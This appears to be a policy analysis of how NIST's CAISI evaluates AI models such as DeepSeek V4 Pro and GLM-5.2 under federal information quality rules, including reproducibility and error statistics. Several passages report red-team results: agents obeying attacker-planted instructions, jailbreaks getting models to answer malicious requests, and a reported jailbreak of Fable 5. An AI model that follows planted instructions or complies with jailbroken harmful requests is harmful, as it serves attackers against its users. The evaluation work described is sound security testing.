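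In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI do not say who built The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network used in the test. They describe it only as one of a kind that is "expert-built". *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) traces the network to UK AISI's research on multi-step cyberattacks, by Folkerts and colleagues. A brochure from the security company SpecterOps (2026) quotes UK AISI thanking the firm for designing and building the networks behind that research. SpecterOps therefore probably built The Last Ones, although the brochure does not mention it by name. The firm was working for UK AISI, not NIST, but a reader of NIST's page would still need both the second paper and the brochure to make even a good guess at the builder.

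CAISI handles developers' claims much better. In its GLM-5.2 report, it separates Z.ai's results from its own and comments on the difference. Z.ai had placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI accepted that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

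CAISI also disclosed that it had used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the mathematics tests, and that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. If a short prompt can change scores that much, a contractor's scoring decisions could too, and readers have the same interest in knowing about them.

Checking a contractor's work is sometimes more useful than crediting the contractor. CAISI says it ran GLM-5.2 on its own cloud-based servers, but doesn't name the company that supplied them. The omission does little harm because CAISI first reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests, which is good evidence that the setup worked. CAISI could check contracted tasks similarly by having a second team solve a sample and reporting how many of those tasks were faulty.

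NIST usually names its partners when it signs an agreement but not when it reports a result. It announced the research agreement with OpenMined and an arrangement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems that the government might buy, so it shows little sign of wanting to hide its partners in general.

### Secretary Lutnick's statement on DeepSeek

An agency can also err by claiming more than the measurements support. NIST's announcement of the DeepSeek evaluation placed a statement by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick above the list of key findings. Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

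The claim about dominance exaggerates a real result. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity, but this compares only the top model from each side. CAISI's December 2025 evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, includes scores for several of the same models on eight benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.1 scored higher than OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on six of the eight, and higher than Anthropic's Opus 4 on three. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5 led V3.1 by only 89.8 to 89.0.

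The claim about danger has better support for DeepSeek. In CAISI's tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the same model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These are serious weaknesses in a product that a company might use to handle email or run code. But they are different from deliberate sabotage, and Hartford objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft by the models.

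Lutnick's larger mistake was to generalize from DeepSeek to "foreign AI". CAISI had tested three models from one Chinese company, which is no basis for a judgment about French or Canadian models, or even about other Chinese ones. When CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, none of the 31 publicly available hijacking attacks it tried succeeded, though the model resisted attacks tailored to it less well than closed American models did. Lutnick's word "shortsighted" is also a judgment about policy, which no benchmark could establish.

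The report contained much more cautious language. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, quoted a passage stating that the inclusion of models did not imply endorsement or "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task". CAISI also acknowledged that its measurements had methodological limitations. That acknowledgment is useful, but the statement about superiority is hard to take seriously in a report whose main finding was that American models performed better. Such notices are meant for brand names mentioned incidentally, and CAISI applied one to a ranking.

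Lutnick's statement promoted American AI in general, using a comparison in which every American model came from OpenAI or Anthropic. It was not a product endorsement in the usual sense, because he did not recommend any company's product. The statement also makes it very hard for the department to argue later that the evaluation was its scientists' research rather than an official position.

Outsiders treated the DeepSeek report as official. According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*, Representative Darin LaHood hoped the report would win more support for a bill to ban DeepSeek on government devices.

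The institute's later reports on Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no statement from the secretary. They still compare Chinese models unfavorably with the best American ones, and the first interpretation of the results in each report is the institute's own.

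## Deciding whether a finding is "influential"

An official report can attract plenty of attention without being "influential" under the quality rules. If a report is influential, NIST has to get it peer reviewed before release and disclose much more about its data and methods. NIST avoids both requirements by maintaining that it publishes nothing influential. That is believable for most of a measurement laboratory's work, but less so for reports on how capable and how safe a named AI product is.

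### The definition and the narrower test

NIST uses OMB's definition, under which scientific information is influential if the agency can reasonably conclude that the information has or will have a "clear and substantial impact" on major public policies or on private-sector decisions. NIST has to judge this by what it can foresee, so it would not break the rule just because a report unexpectedly moved a market. But the definition also covers an impact that is already happening, so a report can become influential after its release.

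The definition refers to policies "or" private decisions, so an impact on companies alone is enough. NIST's guidelines also define "influential" by itself, but with "and", which would require both kinds of impact. Their definition of "influential scientific information" uses "or", as OMB's text does, and should govern because it is more specific and AI evaluations are scientific information.

OMB memorandum M-19-15, *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (Vought, 2019), gives a narrower test for policy decisions. Information is influential when it is a principal basis for a federal official's decision. It meets this test if, without it, the official would have found it difficult to reach the same decision, or the decision would lose its fundamental scientific, financial or statistical support.

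Suppose an agency bans an AI model from its computers after an evaluation shows that the model obeys instructions planted by attackers. The evaluation is influential if the ban is based on it and the agency has no other evidence that the model does this. If the agency would have banned the model anyway because of who made it, the evaluation is not influential, even if the ban is important.

The test is hard to meet, since federal decisions usually have several grounds, but it applies only to policy decisions, and Vought wrote no equivalent for private ones. His example of influential information was the main federal economic indicators, such as the unemployment rate and gross domestic product (GDP), which matter to many people's decisions, not just one federal official's. OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), which answers agencies' questions, confirms that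 M-19-15 builds on the 2002 guidelines and does not replace them, so an impact on private decisions still counts.

Each agency may define "influential" in light of the issues it handles. Many had simply copied OMB's definition, so Vought directed agencies to list the influential types of information they produce and to set up "a rigorous process" for judging everything else. Program managers could then decide early in a project whether its information would be influential.

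### The threshold for "highly influential"

Some influential information is also a "highly influential scientific assessment", which needs stricter peer review. An assessment evaluates a body of scientific or technical knowledge, typically by combining several kinds of data and using professional judgment where the evidence is uncertain. OMB's examples include technology assessments and hazard determinations. An assessment is highly influential if it could have an impact of more than $500 million in any year, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if it attracts significant interest from other agencies.

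OMB's first draft of the Peer Review Bulletin made the category much wider, with a threshold of $100 million and no restriction to assessments, according to OMB's *Summary of Public and Agency Comments on Proposed Bulletin on Information Quality* (2004). After extensive comments that this was too broad, OMB raised the threshold to $500 million and limited the category to assessments. The other criteria have no dollar threshold, and many government reports on frontier AI could meet at least one of them.

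Either NIST or the head of OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs can determine that an assessment is highly influential. The definition is less clear on whether that official can overrule an agency that denies the information is influential at all.

A finding can be influential even if a contractor did the work behind it. OMB's *Final Information Quality Bulletin for Peer Review* (2005) does not directly cover studies that consultants or companies supply to the government. It does apply if an agency disseminates that material, for instance as the basis for its own factual finding, and the dissemination is influential. If NIST based an influential finding on a contractor's hacking tasks, the tasks would therefore come under review as part of that finding.

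### NIST's statement that it publishes nothing influential

By February 2013, NIST had stated on its website that, based on a review it did not describe, it believed it did not produce or sponsor influential scientific information. It repeated the statement in August 2019, in an update that also committed it to following M-19-15. NIST reproduced OMB's instruction to list influential types of information and to set up a rigorous process, but it listed no types and described no process.

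The current guidelines, updated on July 8, 2026, are a little firmer. In a footnote, NIST now states that it produces no influential information, where it previously wrote that it "believes" it produces none. In the main text, NIST writes that it does not anticipate disseminating any because it is "a non-regulatory federal agency".

NIST also instructs program managers to consider a product influential when it represents an official agency view and meets the M-19-15 test. NIST's statement about what it anticipates is therefore a forecast, not an exemption. A program manager could in principle conclude that a particular AI evaluation is influential, in which case the footnote would be wrong.

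July 8, 2026, is also the date on the cover of the GLM-5.2 report, though this doesn't show how NIST classified that report. NIST had already published several evaluations when it updated the text and kept the statement, so the statement is not just a leftover from before NIST tested AI models.

### Does it matter that NIST is not a regulator?

NIST's reason has some merit. Unlike a regulator that can restrict a chemical it finds dangerous, NIST cannot ban a model or fine its developer. Anyone who acts on an evaluation makes a separate decision, usually for other reasons too, such as price, legal advice, other test results or distrust of the country the model comes from. A single report will therefore seldom be a principal basis for the decision under M-19-15. NIST can also point to its discretion, because OMB wanted agencies to interpret "influential" consistently with their own guidelines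 as well as OMB's. A critic would probably have to show that NIST's view is unreasonable, not just that another view is better.

However, OMB dropped a rule based on regulation. Its 2003 draft of the Peer Review Bulletin focused on "regulatory" information, but commenters objected that it would be difficult to tell in advance which information might later support a regulation, so OMB switched to "influential" information. In the final bulletin, OMB noted that information can have a significant economic impact without being part of a rulemaking. OMB gave the example that how the government characterizes a technology can affect whether it is economically viable, which is closely applicable to AI evaluations. OMB added that a federal risk assessment can influence what state, local and international bodies do.

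GDP is another counterexample. OMB counts it as influential, even though the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which calculates it, is a statistical agency in the Commerce Department and not a regulator.

M-19-15 also makes NIST's findings more likely to count as influential, because its test concerns a decision by "a federal decision-maker", who need not belong to the agency that published the information. A NIST evaluation could be a principal basis for a decision by the Defense Department, or by another part of Commerce.

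Another gap in NIST's instruction to program managers is that it refers them only to the test for federal policy decisions. A manager who followed it literally would never ask whether a report might lead thousands of companies to drop a model. NIST kept private sector decisions in its definition, so this looks more like an oversight than a deliberate use of its discretion. The department has also acted as if it expected such reports to change private decisions. When the DeepSeek evaluation came out, Secretary Lutnick used it to warn against relying on foreign AI.

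The critics have the better argument here. NIST's lack of regulatory power makes its reports less likely to be influential, but it isn't enough to rule out every report in advance. NIST's position would be much stronger if it had looked at AI evaluations specifically and explained why they don't meet the definition.

### What three federal actions relied on

A federal decision that depended on a published evaluation would support the critics' case more than any argument about definitions would. Three federal actions in 2026 are the obvious places to look for such a decision.

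On March 18, the institute signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for the federal government. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), the institute will help develop ways to evaluate AI systems on USAi, a platform agencies use to try out and adopt them. GSA says the institute will provide tools, advice on choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and guidelines and checklists for other agencies. Neither announcement mentions relying on the institute's published reports on particular models.

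If agencies do their own testing with the institute's methods, they will base their purchases mainly on their own results. A published checklist could become influential, for example if GSA refused to offer any model that failed it. A report on one model would be influential if GSA excluded that model because of it.

President Trump's June 2 executive order on early access to models has even less connection to published findings. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) refers in general terms to "new national security considerations" and cites no evaluation by the institute or anyone else. Executive orders seldom cite technical reports, so this doesn't prove that the drafters ignored the institute's work. But nobody could show from the text that a CAISI finding was a principal basis for the order.

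The order also gives NIST a minor role in future decisions. The director of the National Security Agency determines which models are "covered frontier models", and a classified benchmarking process assesses models' cyber capabilities. The officials who design that process must consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, but need not use NIST's results. The administration has not released the voluntary framework that the order called for, so outsiders cannot check whether published evaluations have any role in it.

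The export-control action against Anthropic is the hardest case, because an official did point to the institute. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that it needed an export license. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the requirement covered access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

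The evidence that became public came from companies. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, formerly the administration's AI and crypto czar, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The Decoder, citing Axios, reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials.

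Anthropic disputed the report's importance because every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. The government's reasoning was harder to examine because the government had published neither the order nor the reason for it, as noted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export-control bureau, gave a House committee a different account in July. S&P Global (2026) quoted him as saying the action was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of the model's dissemination, not on a phone call. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department, and named CAISI.

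This is good evidence that the department looks to the institute for such assessments, but weak evidence that a CAISI assessment led to the letter, because Kessler seems to have been describing a division of labor. There was also little time for new testing. The Decoder reports that the other companies contacted officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and that the order went out at 5:20 p.m. that Friday. But the institute may have had earlier results, since Anthropic had been working with the government on pre-release model testing for nearly two years.

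CAISI's work is more likely to have influenced the decision to lift the controls. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, though the company had an interest in publicizing that verdict. In a June 26 letter that let some trusted users return to Mythos 5, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the risks (Axios, 2026, *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*). Four days later the department relaxed the remaining controls, and Lutnick confirmed this on X (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

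Even if CAISI's tests decided the matter, that would not make any of its published reports influential. The quality rules do not cover unpublished results, so these can have drastic consequences for a company without OMB's bulletin requiring peer review.

The episode weakens NIST's stated reason, because an agency without regulatory power can evidently supply the basis for a regulator's decision. One bureau of the Commerce Department restricted a product, and its head named a NIST institute as the place where the department assesses such risks.

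### The GLM-5.2 report as a worked example

An agency should decide whether a finding is influential before publishing it. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI completed the assessment on July 8 and NIST released it on July 17. In those nine days, a program manager could have worked through the following questions.

The report is almost certainly an official view of NIST, since CAISI opens each part of the results with a statement labeled "CAISI Overall Assessment". That would change only if NIST could show that the report was a fundamental research communication.

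To tell whether a finding is a principal basis for a federal decision, one must identify a particular decision, such as an order barring GLM-5.2 from an agency's systems, and know the reasons for it. Officials could do without some of CAISI's findings more easily than others. For example, CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. An official could learn much the same elsewhere, because Z.ai published its own coding results and anyone can download the model and test it.

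The security findings would be harder to replace. Z.ai reported no results on cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, and CAISI used private benchmarks for much of this testing. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 never refused any of 10 tasks that involved developing software exploits, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. An official might have no comparable source for restricting the model on these grounds, but would not need the report to restrict it because its developer is Chinese.

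Without a decision of the first kind, the report does not meet the M-19-15 test. It probably would if an agency document attributed an important restriction mainly to CAISI's security results.

The report might well affect some private sector decisions, but that alone does not make its impact clear and substantial. CAISI called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, which could attract businesses, while the security findings could put them off. Better evidence would be a large cloud company citing the report when it dropped the model, or a survey in which many buyers named the report as a reason for their choice. If NIST had no such evidence and no good reason to expect it, it could reasonably conclude that the report would not have a clear and substantial impact on private sector decisions. NIST would still need to consider the question, and its instruction to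 program managers does not require that.

If the report were influential, it would probably also be a scientific assessment. NIST could argue that CAISI produced original test data and did not evaluate a body of knowledge. But CAISI combined results from many benchmarks, including older ones, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulty together. It also weighed Z.ai's claims against its own results and reached conclusions qualified by "probably". This work is close to OMB's description of an assessment, though a table of scores alone would not be.

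The $500 million threshold is harder to apply. CAISI gives Z.ai's market value as $65 billion on July 17, so a fall of less than 1% in the share price would reduce that value by more than $500 million. However, a share price reflects expected profits over many years, and OMB's threshold concerns the impact in a single year. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million. If it kept doubling every year, as it has since 2022, it would not pass $500 million until 2028. Revenue also leaves out businesses that run the free model without paying Z.ai, and their gains or losses could be larger. A credible estimate of how many of these businesses would switch models because of the report could settle whether the impact meets the threshold.

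NIST might not need that estimate, because significant interest from other agencies is enough. The multi-agency TRAINS Taskforce suggests that such interest exists, although a program manager would want evidence of interest in this report. This report is harder to call novel or precedent-setting than the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, because CAISI had assessed several Chinese models before this report.

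These criteria apply only to information that is already influential. A single important federal decision based on the security findings could therefore make the GLM-5.2 report subject to the stricter requirements as well as the ordinary ones.

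## Meeting the standard of objectivity and reproducibility

Every NIST AI report that the quality rules cover must be objective, whether or not it is influential. Results must be reproducible only if the information is influential, although some of NIST's other policies require nearly as much.

### Substance and presentation

OMB divides objectivity into substance and presentation. In substance, information must be accurate, reliable and unbiased, and the agency must produce it with sound statistical and research methods. The agency must also present the information clearly, completely and in its proper context. It should disclose sources of error and identify its sources and supporting data, so that readers can judge whether to doubt them.

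An accurate number can still fail the objectivity standard because of how it is presented. Suppose a report gives a model's score on a hacking test as 40% but omits that the testers stopped every attempt after ten minutes. Many readers will take 40% as the most the model can achieve. OMB expects an agency to release additional facts when information would be misleading without them.

NIST asks for accuracy "to an acceptable degree of error", which depends on the information's importance and intended use, the time available and the cost. It judges accuracy as of the date of release. This standard is reasonable for reports on AI models, which newer models overtake within months, but it leaves NIST a lot of discretion.

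NIST has less discretion over stating uncertainty. Its Policy 1800.00 requires a quantitative statement of uncertainty with most of its measurement results, including those from applied research. A benchmark score is a measurement in any ordinary sense, so this policy is probably the clearest reason for CAISI to publish error figures, whether or not a report is influential.

### Reproducibility when the data are secret

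A result is reproducible if an independent analysis of the same data, by identical methods, would give a similar result. The more important the information, the less imprecision OMB tolerates. Agencies need only disclose enough for a qualified outsider to redo the work. OMB thought this disclosure would mainly help outsiders see how much a result depended on the agency's choices, and secondarily help them find errors. OMB does not expect agencies to repeat every analysis before publishing it. It also rejected a suggestion to require independent confirmation of the results first, because a government analysis is often the only one on its subject.

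For an AI evaluation, the original data are the model's recorded answers and actions. Grading those records again is a reanalysis, while running the model again is a new experiment, which OMB does not require. OMB recognized that some data cannot be replicated, such as data on people's exposure to radiation after Chernobyl. The same difficulty arises when a developer withdraws a model from service, but NIST could still let someone check the result if it had saved the records. NIST's notebook policy already requires laboratory staff to keep their data and results retrievable.

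The reproducibility standard does not override trade secrets, privacy or other confidentiality protections. When an agency withholds data or methods behind an influential result to protect confidentiality, it must apply and document "especially rigorous robustness checks", which test whether the result survives a change in method. As in every case, it must also disclose the specific data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions it used. For a private set of hacking tasks, CAISI could grade the answers with a second program, vary the prompt, or recalculate the score without the easiest tasks, and publish all of those results without revealing a task. OMB lets each agency define its own robustness checks, but NIST's guidelines define none, presumably because NIST expects to publish nothing influential.

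Outsiders can also replicate analyses of secret data. OMB suggested letting a qualified outsider repeat the analysis under the same confidentiality terms as the original researchers, and cited a reanalysis of two major studies of air pollution and mortality. In 2019 Vought recommended "tiered access", in which an agency prepares several versions of a data set and gives the most detailed ones only to authorized researchers. For a benchmark, that could mean publishing a few sample tasks and letting a vetted laboratory run the rest.

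Vought also directed agencies to publish any specialized computer code behind an influential analysis, where law and policy allow. NIST (2019) listed the parts of his memorandum that it was committed to following, but left out everything on reproducibility. In its current guidelines, NIST states that its information will meet OMB guidelines, including the whole memorandum, so the omission probably has little legal effect now.

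A report can also become subject to the reproducibility standard years after its release. OMB gave the example of an agency that bases a major regulation on studies that were not considered influential when they were published. Before proposing the regulation, the agency must check whether the results can be reproduced. If they can't, it may rely on them only if it meets the requirements on transparency and robustness checks. If the Commerce Department's export-control bureau based a rule on CAISI's security tests of GLM-5.2, it would need CAISI's records to make that check. Saving the records costs much less than repeating the tests, which may no longer be possible by then.

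### Outside information "of known quality"

The rule most relevant to contracted work is that outside information in a NIST product must be "of known quality", with its limits disclosed. This rule applies to both influential and ordinary information. Information can be of known quality and still contain errors. If reviewers check a contractor's 100 tasks and find four faulty ones, the set is of known quality, and NIST can remove those four or report them. The quality of unchecked tasks is unknown, even if they all happen to be sound. A contractor's good reputation is some evidence of quality, but it is a poor substitute for testing the tasks.

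Both third-party information and NIST's own data must come from sound research methods, so NIST would gain little by arguing that tasks written to its specification and under its contract are not third-party information. For influential findings, Vought's memorandum also requires agencies to explain the scope of outside data and how they were generated, in enough detail for the public to reproduce the agency's conclusions.

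### What the 2025 executive order adds

In May 2025, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* stated that federal science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, collaborative, skeptical of its own assumptions, structured so that hypotheses can be falsified, subject to unbiased peer review, accepting of negative results, and free of conflicts of interest. Parts of the order repeat older rules, such as the requirement to release the data and models behind influential information.

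The order's rules on communication also cover information that is not influential. Federal employees must keep what they say consistent with the analysis, communicate the degree of uncertainty, and mention the material assumptions behind any scientific model they use. An official who announced that a Chinese AI model was eight months behind, without mentioning how CAISI calculated the gap, would have trouble meeting that standard.

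The order also requires agencies to hold contractors to its rules as though they were employees, as far as this is practicable and lawful. The IQA guidelines put the duty on NIST alone, but a contract clause based on the order could give a firm such as Analygence its own duty to report uncertainty and conflicts of interest.

However, the order may not apply to much of CAISI's work, because agency heads decide how far it applies to actions that pertain to a national security function. CAISI's main assignment is to test for national security risks, so the secretary of commerce could reasonably claim that discretion. The IQA guidelines have no such general exemption, though OMB lets agencies allow temporary waivers in urgent situations. The order also gives outsiders no right they can enforce in court.

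The Center for Open Science (COS) has long supported several of the practices in the order, but it said the order applies them in a way that is counterproductive to open science's purpose of accelerating discovery. The order's enforcement section gives some reason for concern because it puts a senior appointee, possibly a political one, in charge of evaluating alleged violations and correcting the science. The appointee could use that power to fix real errors or to pressure scientists with unwelcome results.

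The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) followed in August. The department had paused its January 2025 scientific integrity order and expected to replace it by the end of 2025. The replacement appears to be the scientific integrity order that took effect in August 2026, about eight months late.

In its part of the plan, NIST committed to revising its directives and training, and to making all its scientific outputs reproducible and transparent "as feasible". It set no specific standard for AI evaluations. Its proposed measures of progress include the number of agreements with outside organizations and the percentage of award solicitations that discuss the nine properties. The most useful is the percentage of peer-reviewed publications that are freely available with their full data. None of the listed measures counts how many of NIST's results anyone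 has reproduced.

### NIST's guidance for evaluators

NIST has begun to write more specific guidance on testing AI. It sought comments until March 31, 2026, on a first draft of NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. CAISI's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledged that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". The draft covers benchmark design and the reporting of results, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark*.

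According to NIST's summary, a companion publication on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, argues that evaluations are more valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analyzing the results. Such a model makes clear what a score is meant to estimate. A score of 40% on 285 hacking tasks could describe performance on those tasks only, or it could estimate performance on hacking tasks in general. The second claim is much more useful but less certain, because a different set of 285 tasks might have been harder.

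The November 2026 draft, SP 2400-801, covers how to measure uplift, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027. Uplift studies need their own guidance because their results depend on the participants as well as the model.

CAISI wrote AI 800-2 for voluntary adoption, so departing from it does not break a quality rule. But the rules require "sound statistical and research methods" without listing any. A critic who found that a CAISI report did not follow CAISI's own advice would have a good argument that the methods were unsound.

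### Checks for a model evaluation

The table restates the general rules as checks for a model evaluation and shows what CAISI disclosed in its GLM-5.2 report. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Check | What a reader needs | What CAISI disclosed for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact parameters and their numerical precision | The public download, in the compressed FP8 version that Z.ai itself seems to serve |
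| Settings | The reasoning level, the sampling settings and the number of attempts | Developer-recommended settings and maximum thinking, but no number of attempts |
| Prompts | The wording, and how much it affects scores | The full mathematics prompt and its effect |
| Token budget | How much a model could read and write before the testers stopped it | 1 million weighted tokens on two agent tests and 500,000 on another, and 300 messages per task on ExploitBench |
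| Agent software | The program that gave the model its tools | The standard agent in Inspect, a testing program, adjusted for ExploitBench |
| Grading | Who or what marked the answers, and how reliably | The measure used for each test, but not the names of the AI models that graded some answers |
| Contamination | Whether the model could have seen the answers in training or found them online | That one software test was uncontaminated, but not whether agents had internet access |
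| Private tests | What is secret, and who else has checked it | Which tests are private, but no outside check |
| Withdrawn models | The test dates, and whether the records survive | Neither |

The weighted budget is the sum of 100% of the tokens a model writes, plus 23% of the new tokens it reads, plus 2% of all the tokens it reads, including new and repeated ones. An agent that wrote 100,000 tokens and read 5 million, of which 200,000 were new, would use 246,000 weighted tokens. The budget affects the scores. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, agent software and budget.

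CAISI checked its setup for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by reproducing the developers' scores. It used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for both models and added a mathematics test for GLM-5.2. But these are question-and-answer tests, so they cannot reveal faults in the agent software, which matters most for the coding and hacking results. CAISI does not print the developers' scores beside its own, so readers cannot see how closely the two matched.

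An outsider could repeat much of the work on GLM-5.2, because the model and several of the benchmarks are public. The comparison with American models would be harder to repeat, even while those models are still in service, because CAISI ran its capability tests on versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that the public cannot use, with some safeguards disabled.

For security and safeguards, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them and the Chinese models without extra protections, as someone hosting them would probably run them. This is a fair comparison of products, and CAISI explains it, but it does not isolate how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

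CAISI should explain in more detail how it graded the safeguard tests. It used AI models to judge whether an answer fully complied with a dangerous request, but did not name these models or report how often people agreed with them. It does say that its biology test measures compliance and detail, "not accuracy", so a model could score as dangerous by giving a detailed wrong answer. In the cyber test, CAISI picked the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. If it chose and scored them on the same 30 requests, the success rates would be slightly too high, because some jailbreaks would look best by luck. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking test by using a separate set of examples to choose the attacks.

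The September 2025 DeepSeek evaluation was broader, with seven models and 19 benchmarks. In its announcement, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, but it did not give the underlying rates. A fourfold difference could mean 4% compared with 1%, or 80% compared with 20%, which would matter very differently to a user.

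CAISI has published cost comparisons that favor American models and others that favor Chinese ones, which is decent evidence that it does not simply publish whatever favors American companies. In 2025 it found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American competitor, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI explained how it had chosen the competitor and why it had excluded two other benchmarks.

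### Reading the error figures

The results table for GLM-5.2 gives most scores with a ± figure but does not define it. The captions of the accompanying charts describe their error bars as standard errors, which measure how much a score typically differs from its true value by chance.

For a success rate *p* over *n* independent attempts, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of 285 hacking challenges, so its standard error is √(0.393 × 0.607/285) = 0.029, which matches the 2.9 points in the table.

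The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 ± 4.5 on PortBench, the private program-rewriting test. It compares with two other models as follows.

| Compared with | Score | Gap | Standard error of gap | 95% interval for gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 2.1 | 7.0 | −11.7 to 15.9 |
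| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 to 30.8 |

The result does not distinguish GLM-5.2 from V4 Pro, and either could be well ahead. The gap with Opus 4.8 is more than three standard errors and very unlikely to be due to chance. Both calculations treat the scores as independent. Because the models attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task would probably give narrower intervals, but CAISI has not published the task-level results.

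One of V4 Pro's scores has no error figure. CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 hacking challenges and used a statistical model to estimate, or "impute", a full score of 32%. It marked the score as imputed in both reports, which is good practice, but did not say how many challenges V4 Pro attempted. GLM-5.2 scored 7.3 points higher. If V4 Pro had attempted every challenge, its standard error would have been about 2.8 points, and GLM-5.2's lead would have been only 1.8 times the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Because V4 Pro attempted fewer, the evidence for the lead is probably weaker.

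The error figures also suggest details that CAISI did not report. V4 Pro scored 73.6 ± 2.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, which CAISI says has 489 problems. That score on 489 problems would have a standard error of 2.0. An error of 2.8 fits about 250 problems, so CAISI may have run V4 Pro on only about half the test. On OTIS-AIME, a mathematics test with 30 questions, GLM-5.2's score of 98.6 ± 0.8 fits 210 answers, or seven attempts at each question.

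Treating 210 answers to 30 questions as independent understates the uncertainty about how the model would do on new questions. The problem is most obvious for GPT-5.5, which scored 100.0 ± 0.0 on the same test. A model that would get about one in ten similar questions wrong has roughly a 5% chance of getting all 30 right. CAISI could keep readers from underestimating this uncertainty by printing the number of questions and attempts beside each score.

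A standard error accounts only for random variation. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores dropped by 5 to 10% without Z.ai's prompt, which is several times the reported standard error of about one point. The ± figures are therefore the minimum uncertainty.

### Was DeepSeek eight months behind?

CAISI's best-known estimate is that V4 Pro's capabilities lagged the American frontier by about eight months. CAISI calculated this using item response theory, as it later did for GLM-5.2. In this theory, a model with ability *θ* succeeds at a task of difficulty *δ* with probability σ(*θ* − *δ*), where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time.

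CAISI fitted these values to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks and rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 ± 27 (95% intervals). On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about three-quarters of the time. CAISI found V4 Pro's ability similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

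The most direct challenge comes from DeepSeek's own results. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI replied that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance, not picked them for their results. That is a good answer to a charge of cherry-picking, since DeepSeek could choose its tests after seeing the scores. CAISI also used two non-public tests, which developers had less chance to train on.

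It is a weaker answer to the objection that a single number hides too much. V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests and on FrontierScience, and was within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond. It was far behind on PortBench (44% against 60%), on the hacking challenges (32% against 46%) and on ARC-AGI-2, a private test of abstract reasoning (46% against 63%). By these results, V4 Pro had roughly caught up with Opus 4.6, then two months old, in mathematics and science but not in other areas. CAISI could fairly respond that most of the mathematics scores were above 90%, where a test cannot distinguish strong models well.

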